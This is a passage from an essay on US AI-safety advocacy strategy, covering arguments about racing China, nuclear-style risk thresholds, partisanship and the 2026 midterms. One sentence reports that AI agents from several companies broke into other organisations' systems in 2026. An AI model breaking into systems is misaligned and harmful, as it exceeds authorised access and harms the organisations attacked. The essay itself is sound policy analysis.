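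Byrne is a lawyer for clients fighting foreign regulators of online speech, so he had reason to see a familiar pattern. His legal point deserves an answer, because a rule about what software a company may build could raise free-speech questions even if it concerns only weapons. His comparison with content moderators is weaker, because an evaluator who finds that a company skipped a promised test isn't judging anyone's opinions.

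Advocates also made themselves look inconsistent. In March 2025 ARI presented itself to the White House as a partner in national security and competitiveness. In 2026 it ran advertisements against Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the draft that would override state laws on AI development. According to Leicht, the ads left out what the draft would do for safety and linked preemption to civil-rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ad ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. An advocacy group can reasonably use different arguments with different audiences, but a Republican aide who saw both campaigns might wonder which one reflected the group's real aims.

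### The argument about China

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of AI Now made the most detailed charge that talk of a race weakens safety. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse both AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of using a supposed arms race to justify putting AI into military systems before it is reliable enough.

Khlaaf and Myers West's argument depends on risk thresholds, the levels of danger above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped establish these thresholds for nuclear power during the Cold War. He proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Starr also believed that President Truman had been right to use the atomic bomb. Khlaaf and Myers West use his example to show that a country can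 compete in an arms race and still hold dangerous technology to a fixed standard.

No government has agreed on a similar number for acceptable risk from AI. Critics argue that without one, technologists decide for themselves how much risk to accept, and fear of China leads them to accept more. The critics also think accepting more risk would backfire militarily, because an enemy could exploit flaws in an unreliable model used in a weapon or a power grid.

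The accusation fits some safety advocates better than others. AE Studio told Republicans that America had to be first to build controllable AGI. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted states to compete over drones but opposed a race to superintelligence. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because the model was too unreliable, which is very close to Khlaaf and Myers West's position. Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss existential risk as speculative. That was easier to do in April 2025 than after the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

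Events since then mostly support the broader worry. When the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). Many of Trump's voters had the same priority in the Politico Poll that Goddard summarised. Advocates had helped tell Republicans that advanced AI would decide which country dominated, and any delay can look dangerous to people who believe that.

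Safety advocates did not give Trump the idea, though. Kraus notes that competition with China had been a theme in Washington for years. In late 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire the most advanced AI, and in January 2025 a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused record losses in Nvidia's shares. Advocates who refused to discuss China that winter would have left the subject to people who wanted to develop AI faster.

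That is the best reply, but it assumes that the security frame was unavoidable. Leicht disagreed in a March 2025 essay in *Threading the Needle*, writing that people were treating AI's move into national security as inevitable when it was not. If he was right, advocates who adopted the frame early helped to make it standard.

By September 2026 some advocates had put the argument about China aside. The letter to the Senate does not mention China and refers to national security only in passing. A similar disagreement about companies continues within the field. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a debate over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing their models or to make sure that the most responsible developers stay ahead. The second option has the same weakness as the argument about China, because each company can consider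 itself the responsible one.

### Does the cause have to be nonpartisan?

The strategy came mostly from a fear that AI safety would become a Democratic cause. If one party came to oppose every safety measure, any law would last only until that party won. Advice that circulated among effective altruists contrasted ozone protection with gun control. Governments protected the ozone layer without much partisan conflict, partly because the evidence was clear and industry helped to design the solution. Gun control was mainly a matter for specialists until 1977, when the National Rifle Association turned to defending the right to bear arms. States then moved towards opposite extremes. The lesson for safety advocates was to neither join the AI ethics movement nor seem to oppose it.

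Eliezer Yudkowsky thought in September 2026 that AI safety was becoming less politically neutral. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about extinction for longer than almost anyone. In a post that Byrne quotes, he wrote that "zero things" mattered more than making survival "a bipartisan project rather than a Democrat-polarized issue", and he begged anyone with political capital to use it for this.

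The evidence of polarization was mixed. Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans in every poll that reported results by party. But Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 17% of both Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity.

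Some conservatives could support the cause even after the left had adopted it. In The American Conservative, Day's *The Left Is Right About AI* (2026) urged the country not to let polarization prevent careful thinking about the technology. The title suggests that, by then, Day's readers saw worry about AI as a left-wing position.

The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, agreed that a more hostile right would be bad, but argued that partisan support does not make a popular issue less popular. He pointed out that Trump had retreated on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis under intense criticism from Democrats, because both policies were unpopular and the criticism hurt him. When Senator Bernie Sanders opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, many people on the right insulted him but agreed with him. Lovely concluded that anyone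 with a large audience could help, and that most large audiences are partisan.

Lovely's examples show that a president may give way under partisan attack. But financial markets also reacted badly to the tariffs, so Democratic criticism may not explain the president's retreat on them. The examples are less convincing about legislation. Large majorities, including most Republicans, have told pollsters for years that they support background checks for all gun buyers, and Congress still has not required them.

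Lovely also limited his claim to issues as prominent and popular as AI regulation had become by late 2026. AI regulation was much less prominent when advocates chose their strategy. In February 2025 Leicht observed that people supported safety rules when pollsters asked, but did not name AI among the issues they cared about most. He thought Republicans associated safety policy with Democrats closely enough to punish it, yet Democrats did not care enough to fight for it. Lovely could therefore be right about 2026 even if advocates were right to avoid partisanship in 2025.

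Openly partisan groups did well in the midterms. Gage reports that two left-leaning populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed 11 candidates between them and that all 11 lost. The count includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, since both groups opposed him, and nearly all the others were Republicans in a very bad year for the party. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October another progressive group, Guardrails Action, had warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules. The losses made that threat more credible, whatever caused them. Republicans who had supported safeguards and lost anyway had no obvious reason to support them again.

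Passing a law still takes votes from both parties. Leicht pointed out in *The Flood* that any major AI bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it. He proposed building many separate organisations with different donors, so that a populist on the left, a moderate who likes technology and a Republican hawk could each support safety for their own reasons. This differs from the older advice because most of the groups would be partisan and only the collection would be balanced. He also accepted that the groups would sometimes contradict each other in public.

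Lovely also wanted to fund groups on the right. He expected them to accept money from a donor who funded both sides, as corporations often do, unless the donor was a famous partisan such as George Soros. That exception may be too narrow, because some of Trump's allies attacked Humans First as a front for effective altruist donors, most of whom are much less famous than Soros.
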